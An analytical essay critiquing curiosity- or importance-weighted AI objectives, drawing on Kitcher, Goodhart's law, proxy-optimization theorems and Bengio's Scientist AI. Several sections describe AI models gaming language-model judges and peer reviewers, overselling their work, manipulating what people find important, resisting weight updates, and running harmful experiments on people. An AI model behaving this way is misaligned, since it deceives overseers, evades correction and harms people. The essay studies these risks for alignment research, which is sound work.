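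The author was answering a friend who expected xAI to keep the world safe by building a maximally curious superintelligence. A child who loves dinosaurs for their own sake may be bored by history homework, and someone else may have the opposite tastes. Curiosity is a preference for some truths over others that differs from person to person. The author thinks no simple formula could capture it, because it grows out of human values. For example, most people would rather hear what Arthur said to Bob about Charlie than how many valence electrons carbon has.

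To make an AI curious in this sense, a designer has to reconcile many people's conflicting preferences about ideas, turn them into an explicit training objective, and make sure the AI really adopts it. The author points out that replacing "ideas" with "outcomes" gives a description of the alignment problem, and concludes that human curiosity is no easier to capture than human goodness.

The parallel with value learning is sound, but it doesn't show that weighting truths by human importance is as hard as aligning a superintelligence. A manager who sets the thermostat in a shared office also has to reconcile people's preferences, express them as a number and get a machine to follow it, which is easier. The difficulty depends on how complicated the preferences are and how much harm a mistake would do.

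An epistemic objective may also require less of the AI than the author assumes. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* distinguishes valuing curiosity for its own sake from behaviour that helps a mind figure out the world, such as noticing surprises and looking for explanations. An AI could investigate dinosaurs well without finding them fascinating. But the designer would still have to get the AI to adopt the weighted sum V as its goal, which may be as hard as giving it any other goal.

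The author's carbon example raises a different problem for the argument. The author calls carbon's number of valence electrons vastly more important than the gossip about Charlie, so people's curiosity is a poor guide to importance. A designer who ignored curiosity and weighted truths by importance alone would still be relying on human values, because importance depends on them too.

### Kitcher on significance

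In "Unacceptable Images" and later chapters of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), Kitcher argues that science aims at significant truths, and that their significance reflects interests people might not have had. On this view, weighting truths by human importance would involve learning human values.

In *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, Brown (2010) explains Kitcher's comparison with maps. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out the hills, which suits a passenger but not a hiker. A map that served every purpose would have to contain everything in the territory, so it would no longer be a map. Kitcher likewise doubts that any one selection of truths could serve every purpose.

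Kitcher finds no good reason, apart from practical and religious ones, to value a purpose that belongs to science itself, such as finding the laws of nature or the fundamental causes of things. He also considers counting how many explanations each truth contributes to, but this can't rank truths because every truth contributes to infinitely many. This is a problem for a designer who wants to weight a question by how much else its answer explains.

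Kitcher's account uses "significance graphs", networks that connect a field's questions, techniques and results. Significance enters the network from practical goals and from broad questions that people are naturally curious about, such as what our hominid ancestors were like. It then passes to narrower questions. A measurement of one molecule can matter because it helps explain how cells work, which helps doctors treat a disease. With such a graph, a designer could ask people to judge only the goals and the broad questions, and an AI could work out many of the other weights.

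Kitcher doesn't think values determine what is true. Chemists may study a molecule today because an earlier generation worried about dangerous workplaces, but the structure they find doesn't depend on anyone's values. In the sum V, people's values therefore affect the weight w(q) but needn't affect the knowledge score K(q). The boiling point of water is the same for everyone, but that doesn't determine how much knowing it should count in an epistemic objective.

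Brown agrees that significance depends on context, but thinks natural curiosity is too weak a source of significance. Kitcher rejected other aims by asking what would be so valuable about them, and Brown asks the same about satisfying curiosity. Curiosity also varies among scientists. Salvador Luria, the Nobel Prize-winning microbiologist, admitted he had little enthusiasm for the "big problems" of the universe or the early Earth.

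Brown starts instead from practices, the things people are trying to do. A problem is significant if it disrupts a practice, and how significant it is depends on the importance of the practice and the severity of the disruption. Even a slight doubt about a vaccine's side effects is significant because vaccination is so important. Brown's account would exclude the pebbles unless somebody's work depended on them. But it requires a ranking of practices, and people with different values would rank them differently.

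### Truths that matter because of the world's structure

Some philosophers think certain truths are better to know than others, regardless of what anyone cares about. Theodore Sider holds that the world has an objective structure, and that people who describe it in the wrong terms fail to understand it even if all their beliefs are true. Hazlett's *Limning Structure as an Epistemic Goal* defends a version of this idea. Roughly, a property is part of the world's structure if things that share it resemble each other and it helps to explain them. Being a brown spider monkey probably qualifies, but being "grue" (either green and observed before a certain date, or blue and observed after it) probably doesn't. Moore's *Carving at the Joints*, a review of Sider's book, notes that people could keep collecting truths without getting closer to this structure.

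*Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (Treanor 2012) offers another way to avoid appealing to human interests. Most people would rather know how stars form than how far apart two grains of sand are, and philosophers usually infer that inquiry aims at something besides truth. Treanor replies that a sentence about how stars form may contain more truth than one about the distance between the grains. Someone who knows that Affan has a daughter and a son knows more than someone who knows only about the daughter, and we can explain why that is better without a standard of importance. Treanor's argument shows that the usual inference is premature, but it doesn't prove that the sentence about stars contains more truth.

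Both views could explain a preference for stars over sand, but neither gives a designer usable weights. Mass and distance are among the best candidates for structural properties, so a weighting based on structure would rank facts about the masses of pebbles and the distances between grains of sand high. It might rank whether a drug is affordable low. Structure may determine which terms an AI should use to describe the world, but it doesn't determine which of the endless questions in those terms are worth answering. Hazlett also takes no position on where structure is found. He allows that it might exist in economics or art criticism, or nowhere at all, so a designer would have to decide.

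Pritchard argues in *Truth as a Fundamental Value* that truth can be a fundamental value without every truth being equally valuable. An epistemic objective can therefore value truth for its own sake and still weight truths unequally. But the weights need a source, and human interests remain the most practical one.

### Reversing the payoffs

Even if a question's importance depends on human values, a designer may be able to estimate it without knowing everything people value. The designer can use the value-of-information formula to test how much the question's weight depends on what someone wants.

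Suppose a disease is spreading through a town by either water or air, and both routes are equally likely. A health officer can afford either to purify the water or to filter the air. The right measure stops the outbreak and the wrong one does nothing. If stopping the outbreak is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, the officer can expect 0.5 by guessing and 1 by finding out the route first, so the value of information is 0.5.

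Suppose a saboteur has the officer's job and wants the disease to spread. The options are the same, but every payoff is reversed. The saboteur also expects 0.5 from guessing, and 1 from finding out the route and choosing the useless measure. The value of information is still 0.5, although the two people want opposite things.

This is true of any choice between two options. Let D be the payoff of the first option minus the payoff of the second. The value of a perfect answer is then

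½ × (E|D| − |E(D)|),

where E is the expected value. Reversing every payoff changes the sign of D, but both terms stay the same. The odds and the size of the stakes can be anything.

Importance in this sense contains less information than value. A designer could give the question about the disease the right weight without knowing whether people want the disease to stop, and no one could work out from the weight what people want. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses the expected loss from not knowing something to interpret measures of uncertainty. For both the officer and the saboteur, the expected loss from not knowing the route is the smaller of the two routes' probabilities.

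The agreement can disappear if there is a third option. Suppose the officer can also evacuate the town, which has a 90% chance of stopping the outbreak whatever the route. The officer can now expect 0.9 without knowing the route, so learning it adds only 0.1. Evacuation is worth only 0.1 to the saboteur, so the saboteur would never choose it.

| Options | Value of knowing the route to the officer | Value to the saboteur |
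|---|---|---|
| Purify the water or filter the air | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, or evacuate the town | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Most real decisions involve more than two options, so a designer usually needs to know something about which results people prefer. The size of the stakes matters even with two options. The drug trial, for example, lost all its value when the side effects were bad enough. To convert side effects into years of healthy life, someone has to judge how bad those effects are compared with an early death.

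Learning importance weights from people is therefore a limited kind of value learning. Gangloff's shared weights predicted fairly well which theorems mathematicians single out, without any information about the mathematicians' politics or goals in life. This is evidence against the claim that people's preferences over ideas are as hard to capture as their idea of the good.

### Why correct weights don't make an AI act well

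An AI that gives the outbreak question the right weight gets full credit for knowing how the disease spreads but none for stopping it, so it has no more reason to act like the officer than like the saboteur.

The AI may also have reasons to cause harm if it can run experiments. *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that even an AI with exactly human curiosity might leave people in poverty to see what they do in desperate circumstances, or stop ageing for only some people because a society with an immortal elite would be interesting to study. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander observes that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. He suggests that a curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group.

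Such an AI might also learn enough about human flourishing and then lose interest in it. Alexander compares this to scientists who made colonies of extremely happy rats, learned what happened, and went back to testing how long rats struggle before they drown.

Weighting questions by importance instead of curiosity wouldn't solve this problem. How people escape poverty matters to many people, so the question would have a large weight. The AI would have a strong reason to run informative experiments on it, including ones that keep some people poor. Medical researchers face a milder version of the same conflict. A longer trial can provide better evidence about a drug, but if the drug is clearly working, there is a strong case for stopping early and offering it to the control group. That case depends on the patients' welfare, which isn't part of V.

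A designer could forbid harmful experiments, but would then have to specify what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. The designer couldn't answer those questions by improving the importance weights.

### Contested subjects

Agreement among mathematicians about which theorems are notable is weak evidence that people would agree about what matters in more divisive subjects. Mathematicians have similar training, and their choice of notable theorems affects hardly anyone's life. People may disagree much more when research competes for public money or affects how they treat one another.

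One of Kitcher's examples is the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator that American physicists wanted to build to look for the Higgs boson. It would have cost about ten times as much as mapping and sequencing genomes, which Congress agreed to fund at around the same time. The physicists thought that learning about the basic constituents of matter was worth the money. The politicians eventually decided that other needs were more urgent, which they could do without disputing any of the physics.

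The disagreement is deeper when some people think a question should not be answered. Kitcher describes disputes over research into whether biology explains inequalities between sexes, races or classes. Supporters say the subject is too important to ignore. Some opponents doubt that the evidence could ever be good enough, and others say that people shouldn't want this knowledge even if it is true. Both sides may agree that the question is important because the answer would affect many lives, and still disagree about whether an AI should investigate it.

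Kitcher also imagines scientists discovering that a certain mixture of broccoli, bananas and bluefish causes an explosion far larger than the one at Hiroshima. Knowing the recipe would matter enormously, but almost everyone would prefer that nobody knew it.

Giving such questions negative weights would reward false forecasts. The AI would do best by maximizing its expected Brier penalty, so if it believed an event had a 70% probability, it should report 0%. A safer design would give these questions zero weight and forbid research on them under a separate rule, but someone would have to decide which questions the rule covers.

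### Whose importance counts

A review of Kitcher's book in American Scientist asks, "Important to whom, and for what purpose?" Musk wanted to avoid choosing a morality for AI, but a designer who uses importance weights has to choose whose interests they represent. *maximal curiousity is not useful* suggests that xAI would probably just use Musk's. Alexander argues that under the plan as a whole, Musk would still be choosing the AI's goals, but indirectly and with no way to undo the choice if it went badly.

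There is no neutral way to combine people's interests. Suppose the only options are to purify the water or filter the air. Knowing how the disease spreads is then worth 0.5 to the officer and 0.5 to the saboteur, so a designer who adds these values gives the question a weight of 1. A designer who adds their payoffs first, treating the pair as one decision-maker, gives it a weight of 0, because the total payoff is 1 whichever measure the pair chooses. Most people would probably prefer to count only the officer, which gives a weight of 0.5, but that requires a judgement about whose aims are legitimate.

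Adding up each person's value of information also has the awkward result that including another person can never lower a question's weight, whatever that person wants. This is because free information never has negative value for someone who uses it well. For example, a poisoner's interest in undetectable poisons would add to the weight the topic gets from a toxicologist's interest.

The designer also has to decide how to compare people's stakes. Suppose a million poor people with a parasitic disease would each pay $1 for research into a cure, and 100,000 richer people would each pay $100 for research into baldness. Weighting by the total people would pay gives baldness ten times the weight of the parasitic disease, while weighting by the number of people affected reverses the ratio. Learning more about either condition would not determine which rule is right.

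Leaving the decision to experts has drawbacks too. Brown argues that if curiosity differs between fields, Kitcher has to choose between devaluing what only specialists care about and letting specialists decide whether their own work matters. He considers the second option elitist.

Kitcher's answer is an ideal he calls "well-ordered science", in which representatives of the public learn what scientists consider significant, then deliberate and try to agree on what to study. According to *Science and the Common Good* (2002), his view that significance depends on context lets democratic processes resolve these questions. A designer could try to approximate this with a panel of citizens, but the panel would have to settle disagreements about values.

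These disagreements may still be easier to settle than disagreements about outcomes, because an AI can study both malaria and knots, but a country can't both permit and ban the same thing. But research time is limited, and Kitcher points out that even harmless research can be unjustified because of the good the researchers could have done instead. If a designer divides an AI's time equally between malaria and knots, each malaria patient may get a much smaller share than each mathematician, because there are far more patients.

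## What happens when importance weights are optimised

Once a designer has decided whose interests count, the AI still needs numerical weights, which in practice a model will have to estimate from people's choices. An agent that pursues those estimates is pursuing a proxy objective. Economists call this danger Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Learned weights might describe people's interests well and still fail when a capable agent searches for whatever has the highest weight.

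### Searching for mistakes

Suppose a model rates 100 important questions as important, but also gives that rating to one trivial question in 1,000. The agent comes up with its own questions and works on those the model rates as important.

| Trivial questions the agent considers | Trivial questions rated important | Trivial share of the agent's work |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 91% |
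| 100 million | 100,000 | 99.9% |

The model is equally accurate in every row. The agent does worse only because it considers more questions, so a more capable agent needs a more accurate model.

The size of the rare, extreme errors matters too. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), optimising a proxy stays useful if extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation stops helping and then makes the true outcome worse. It helps that importance also has extreme values, since a few questions matter enormously. But a model that has learned only the order of people's preferences could easily be wrong by a factor of a million about how much more one question matters than another.

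Learned weights may also reward truths that matter only as a means to something else. People who want a cure, for example, will probably rate a protein measurement as important if it leads to one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a small misplaced reward of this kind is enough to ruin an agent's behaviour. The final goal is worth M, but reaching it commits the agent to a long period with little reward. If the proxy reward is M/20 for each step at an intermediate stage, the agent gets the most reward by staying there forever. Similarly, if a cure has a weight of 1,000 and takes years to find, while a measurement has a weight of 50 and takes a day, the agent will keep measuring. A designer could put all the weight on the cure and let the agent work out which measurements help.

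### Questions unlike the training examples

People's choices provide evidence only about questions they have considered. Models already struggled to predict which AI-written mathematics problems would interest people, and an agent that invents its own questions will go much further from the training data.

Testing the weights on a random sample may not reveal the problem. If the model hugely overrates a type of question that makes up one in a million questions, a sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of that type. An agent looking for high weights would seek out those questions.

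*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised version of this problem. In one example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last makes two trains crash. An AI that agreed with people about the first three settings but valued the crash at 1.0 would choose the crash.

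Cross and colleagues also prove a result for worlds that vary continuously. Suppose training guarantees that an AI's values differ from people's by more than a tiny amount in only a tiny share of possible states. Some values that meet this condition will still lead a powerful enough optimiser to the worst possible state. The proof constructs them by taking people's values and adding a narrow spike at the state people like least. Cross and colleagues call this construction unnatural and don't estimate how likely training is to produce anything like it. But their result means that a high rate of agreement can't by itself guarantee safety.

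### Frozen weights and weights that follow people

An agent can also raise its score by changing what people find important. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) expect AI systems to take an active part in producing and organising knowledge. An AI that reorganises archives, for example, could affect which subjects people still notice. They also expect agents to adapt to each user's preferences through feedback loops, and warn of "epistemic drift" if agents are poorly aligned with human standards of knowledge. These are mostly predictions, although the paper cites early evidence that language models already affect people's political beliefs and choice of words.

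Suppose an AI has measured the mass of 95 million pebbles, and each measurement has an importance weight of 1 in its objective. If the weights follow people's current interests, the AI can gain another 95 million points by persuading people to find pebbles twice as interesting, without learning anything new. Limiting the total weight wouldn't remove the incentive to change people's interests, because the AI could make people lose interest in questions it finds hard, which would leave more of the total for questions it has already answered.

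Freezing the weights at one date removes this reason to influence people, because their later opinions no longer affect the score. But a list of weights frozen in 2018 would contain nothing about COVID-19 vaccines. A designer could instead freeze a model of people's interests and apply it to new facts, so that a new disease would get a large weight because people in 2018 cared about diseases. That still wouldn't account for later changes in what people care about, such as a growing interest in whether fish feel pain.

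Frozen weights also give the agent a reason to resist being updated. New weights would direct its future work towards other questions, and that work would score lower by the current weights.

A compromise is to update the weights every year and score each year's work by the weights set before it began. An agent that cares only about this year's score then gains nothing by changing next year's weights. But many important questions take several years to answer, and an agent that plans that far ahead still gains by changing the weights for later years.

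The designer can't simply forbid the agent to influence what people are interested in, because good research does so all the time. When doctors learned that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, questions about that bacterium became important to ulcer patients. The weights should respond to a discovery like this but not to a publicity campaign that gets people interested in pebbles, so someone has to define the difference between informing people and manipulating them.

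### What the objective leaves out

Even accurate weights are a problem if the objective omits some of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove two theorems about such omissions. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each, other things being equal.
- Limited resources eventually force trade-offs, so that more of one attribute means less of another.
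- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The AI's objective rises with some of the attributes and ignores at least one.
- The AI eventually pushes its objective as high as it can go.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the AI could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

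That may not be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. The main theorem therefore adds a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or lowers utility below any given level. Under this condition, optimising any objective that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes people's utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

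In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) argues that the theorem is less general than it seems. Compactness rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, and the conclusion depends on how far the omitted attributes can fall. In one of his examples, people value the sum of x and y, neither can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. An AI that maximises only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 if both began at 3, but rises from 4 if both began at 2.

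Suppose an AI's objective gives weight to knowledge of diseases but none to knowledge of ecosystems. The AI will completely neglect learning about ecosystems, and might delete what it already knows about them to free up memory. But if complete ignorance scores zero, the loss can't exceed what that knowledge was worth.

The theorem is more worrying for the things people value besides knowledge. The weighted sum V has no term for health, freedom or safety, however well the designer sets the weights. Optimising V can therefore greatly reduce all three, and an AI would have reason to divert resources from hospitals to laboratories if it controlled enough of them.

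Neth proposes a condition that doesn't require unlimited harm. If some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible world with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's, then fully optimising the objective leaves people worse off than when they started. The condition seems reasonable for health. Like the original theorem, though, the result concerns the long run, not how soon the harm would begin.

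An AI can neglect something entirely even when its objective gives that thing some weight. Cross and colleagues describe an AI that runs a restaurant and values both the number of meals it serves and its customers' satisfaction. If it values meals too highly, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and sacrifice satisfaction entirely. An AI that gives weight to both malaria and knots could likewise spend all its time on knots.

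Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective regularly can help. Each new version should cover the attributes people currently care about most, relative to the resources they require. The AI must also avoid wasting resources and change the world slowly enough for people to respond. Neth objects that a designer who could measure how much every attribute matters at every moment would hardly need a proxy.

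Another option is to optimise less. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that even an objective with very little information about people's preferences can improve on doing nothing useful, if the designer chooses it well and limits the AI's capabilities by the right amount. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilizers, which choose at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the best. Choosing from the top 1% makes any option at most 100 times as likely as in a random choice, so an extremely rare mistake stays rare. However, the agent will miss many of the best questions.

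### Experiments on exploited judges

*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which a learned score failed under optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained agents to maximise the score from a model of human preferences, and used a separate, fixed model in place of people. As optimisation increased, the first model's score kept rising, but the second model's score peaked and then fell. Since no people judged the results, the experiment is only indirect evidence about real preferences.

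*Debate as Reward* (2026) comes closer to importance weights. The researchers trained a language model to propose scientific ideas in answer to research questions, with another language model as the judge. The first model exploited the judge in many ways. For example, it left out the idea, got the judge to supply one in its own reasoning, and received credit for it. The researchers then rewrote the judge's instructions and had several AI agents deliberate about each idea. They measured the improvement on 177 expert-annotated examples from several training runs.

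Models can exploit a judge even when the judge has the correct answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rewarded a model after comparing its answers with reference solutions. The model ended up writing only short openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step", with no reasoning after them, and the judge kept rewarding them. A judge of importance would usually have no reference solution to compare answers with.

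AI reviewers make a similar judgement when they assess whether a scientific paper is good enough to publish. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-5-mini with human reviewers on 1,441 papers. The AI agreed fairly well with people about the better papers but overrated the weaker ones. Overrating weak work is the more dangerous error for an agent that chooses its own research, because weak findings are usually easier to produce.

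Presentation alone can also change an AI reviewer's verdict. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a single rewrite by a language model was enough to raise a paper's scores, without hidden instructions or tailoring to the reviewer. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) tested reworded abstracts on 100 papers, and the rewording succeeded more than half the time when the AI reviewer had originally recommended rejection. In *BadScientist* (2025), AI reviewers often accepted fabricated papers, sometimes after raising concerns about their integrity.

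An agent could use the same trick to raise importance weights, by describing a survey of pebbles as foundational work on coastal erosion. A designer could reduce the problem by having a separate system write a plain description of each question. People designed the attacks on AI reviewers, but the models in the two training experiments found their own exploits because these earned reward. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) mentions that exploitation can also happen without training. When one model repeatedly revises its work in response to another's evaluations, the scores can keep rising while the quality falls.

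These experiments also add to the doubts about the research ideas from Tong and colleagues' model, which were rated only by other language models. AI systems may have learned similar habits more generally. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that they often oversell their work and make sloppy results look good, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This is the author's own experience, not a controlled measurement, but it matters because people would most want an AI to seek truth on those tasks.

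### A predictor that waits for questions

If people choose the questions, an AI doesn't need a weighting to decide what to investigate. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the research organisation LawZero, proposes a system called Scientist AI that works this way. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

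The training data distinguish facts from claims. Measurements and mathematical proofs can count as facts. If someone writes that a drug works, the data record that this person made the claim, and the Predictor has to infer whether it is true. A user can then ask whether the drug works, rather than what people tend to write about it.

Training also has to be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses a prediction. Suppose the Predictor forecasts heavy traffic and drivers stay at home. Developers may add this outcome to the data for a later version, but they can't use it to reward the current one, so the Predictor gets no reward for making the world easier to predict.

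Bengio and colleagues prove an upper limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors with similar training scores, before training favours any of them. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. These numbers are illustrative, and the safety case depends on both factors being small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because carrying out a harmful plan would take many coordinated false answers. They expect C to be small because training never directly rewards harmful consequences.

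The proof covers goals that arise within the Predictor, but not honest mistakes or misuse. It also doesn't show that the data contain enough information to recognise every danger. Bengio and colleagues give requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished algorithm. They acknowledge that the Predictor's answers might not reveal everything it has learned, because it might be unable to express some of it in words.

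The Predictor avoids the pebbles because nobody asks about them, but some truths still get more weight than others. People with more access to the system can ask more questions. Important questions that nobody thinks of get no attention, as with the hole in the ozone layer before anyone suspected it. Computing power is limited, so training can't make the Predictor equally accurate about everything, and the mix of training data still favours some subjects.

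Before releasing an answer, the system uses the Predictor to estimate how much doing so would increase the risk of specified harms, and withholds the answer if the increase is above a threshold. Someone has to choose the harms and the threshold, which is a further judgement about values. *AI Safety* (2026) welcomes the Predictor as a way to anticipate risks, but argues that it needs independent verification and operational controls.

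The Predictor doesn't act, but many users want AI that does. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Bengio said he had been extending the design to agents. Such an agent would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose what to do based on those estimates. Bengio said a modified form of training could provide the same kind of guarantee. The paper he and his colleagues published that July excludes agents built on the Predictor from its safety argument.

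An agent that chooses among many actions could end up searching for the Predictor's mistakes again. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one harmful action in a million as safe. An agent that considers ten actions will almost never find one, but an agent that considers a billion will find about a thousand. It will choose one of these if that action seems the best way to reach the user's goal. If the goal is to discover important truths, the agent again needs importance weights.

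Wiblin summarises critics who doubt that the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and who think it may arrive too late to matter. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the time of the interview, while a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models would cost billions. Bengio suggested that a Scientist AI might be more capable than current AI. Wiblin doubted this, since companies would then have a strong reason to invest in it. Bengio replied that companies were too absorbed in competing with one another to try a different method.

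### Uncertain weights

Another design keeps the weights but makes the AI unsure of them, so that it has a reason to consult people. Suppose an AI has time to study either a crop fungus or a medieval chronicle. It thinks the weights are equally likely to be 10 for the fungus and 2 for the chronicle, or 0 for the fungus and 6 for the chronicle. If it has to guess, it chooses the fungus and expects to score 5. If it asks first, it expects to score (10 + 6)/2 = 8, so asking is worth 3 points.

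The AI has less reason to ask as it grows more confident. Once it is 95% sure of the first pair of weights, asking is worth only 0.3, which might be less than the loss from a short delay. Not asking is fine if the AI is right, but if people actually care most about a third subject, neither pair of weights is correct, and the AI may become confident in the wrong answer and stop asking. So the designer's choice of hypotheses about the weights matters as much here as the choice of hypotheses about the world does for information gain.

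The AI's reason to be honest with people depends on what it takes the importance weights to be. If it treats them as whatever numbers people type in at the end, it can raise its score by biasing the survey. Biasing the survey would only give it worse evidence if it instead treats the weights as facts about what people cared about before the AI influenced them.

Deferring to people also brings back the question of whose interests count. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that people can be mistaken about what they ought to value, so an accurate record of their choices doesn't settle what that is.

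People could also stop the AI whenever its work seems to be making things worse. Neth considers this more manageable than building an ideal proxy for every situation, but the AI has to let people stop it. They also have to notice the harm in time, which could be hard if the effects come years later or have several possible causes.

### Several weightings together

A designer could instead use several independently learned weightings and let the AI pursue only questions that are rated important under all of them. If three weightings each misrate one trivial question in 1,000 as important, and their errors are independent, all three will misrate only one in a billion. Among 100 million trivial questions, the expected number wrongly rated important falls from 100,000 with one weighting to 0.1 with all three.

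Requiring all three models to agree also excludes some good questions. If each model recognises 80% of the important questions and their errors are independent, all three recognise only 51%. But their errors are probably at least partly related, because the models learn from similar data and may all overrate questions with impressive wording. An agent that searches for questions all three wrongly rate as important will find these shared errors.

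The models may also use different scales. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) reports on a conference where three AI reviewers scored the same papers under the same instructions. The average score was 2.30 from GPT-5, 3.0 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.23 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between pairs of reviewers averaged 0.48, so they agreed somewhat but often ranked papers differently. If a designer used each paper's lowest score, GPT-5's scores would probably decide most cases because it was the harshest reviewer. Adjusting the scores to a common scale would fix this, but it assumes that the reviewers' standards should count equally.

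Neth notes that even several proxies can all omit something nobody can measure. The rule for combining them also affects whose interests prevail. If patients, engineers and mathematicians each have their own weighting, requiring all three to agree gives each group a veto, so a disease that matters only to its patients gets no research. Adding the weightings avoids the veto, but a huge error in one can outweigh the other two.
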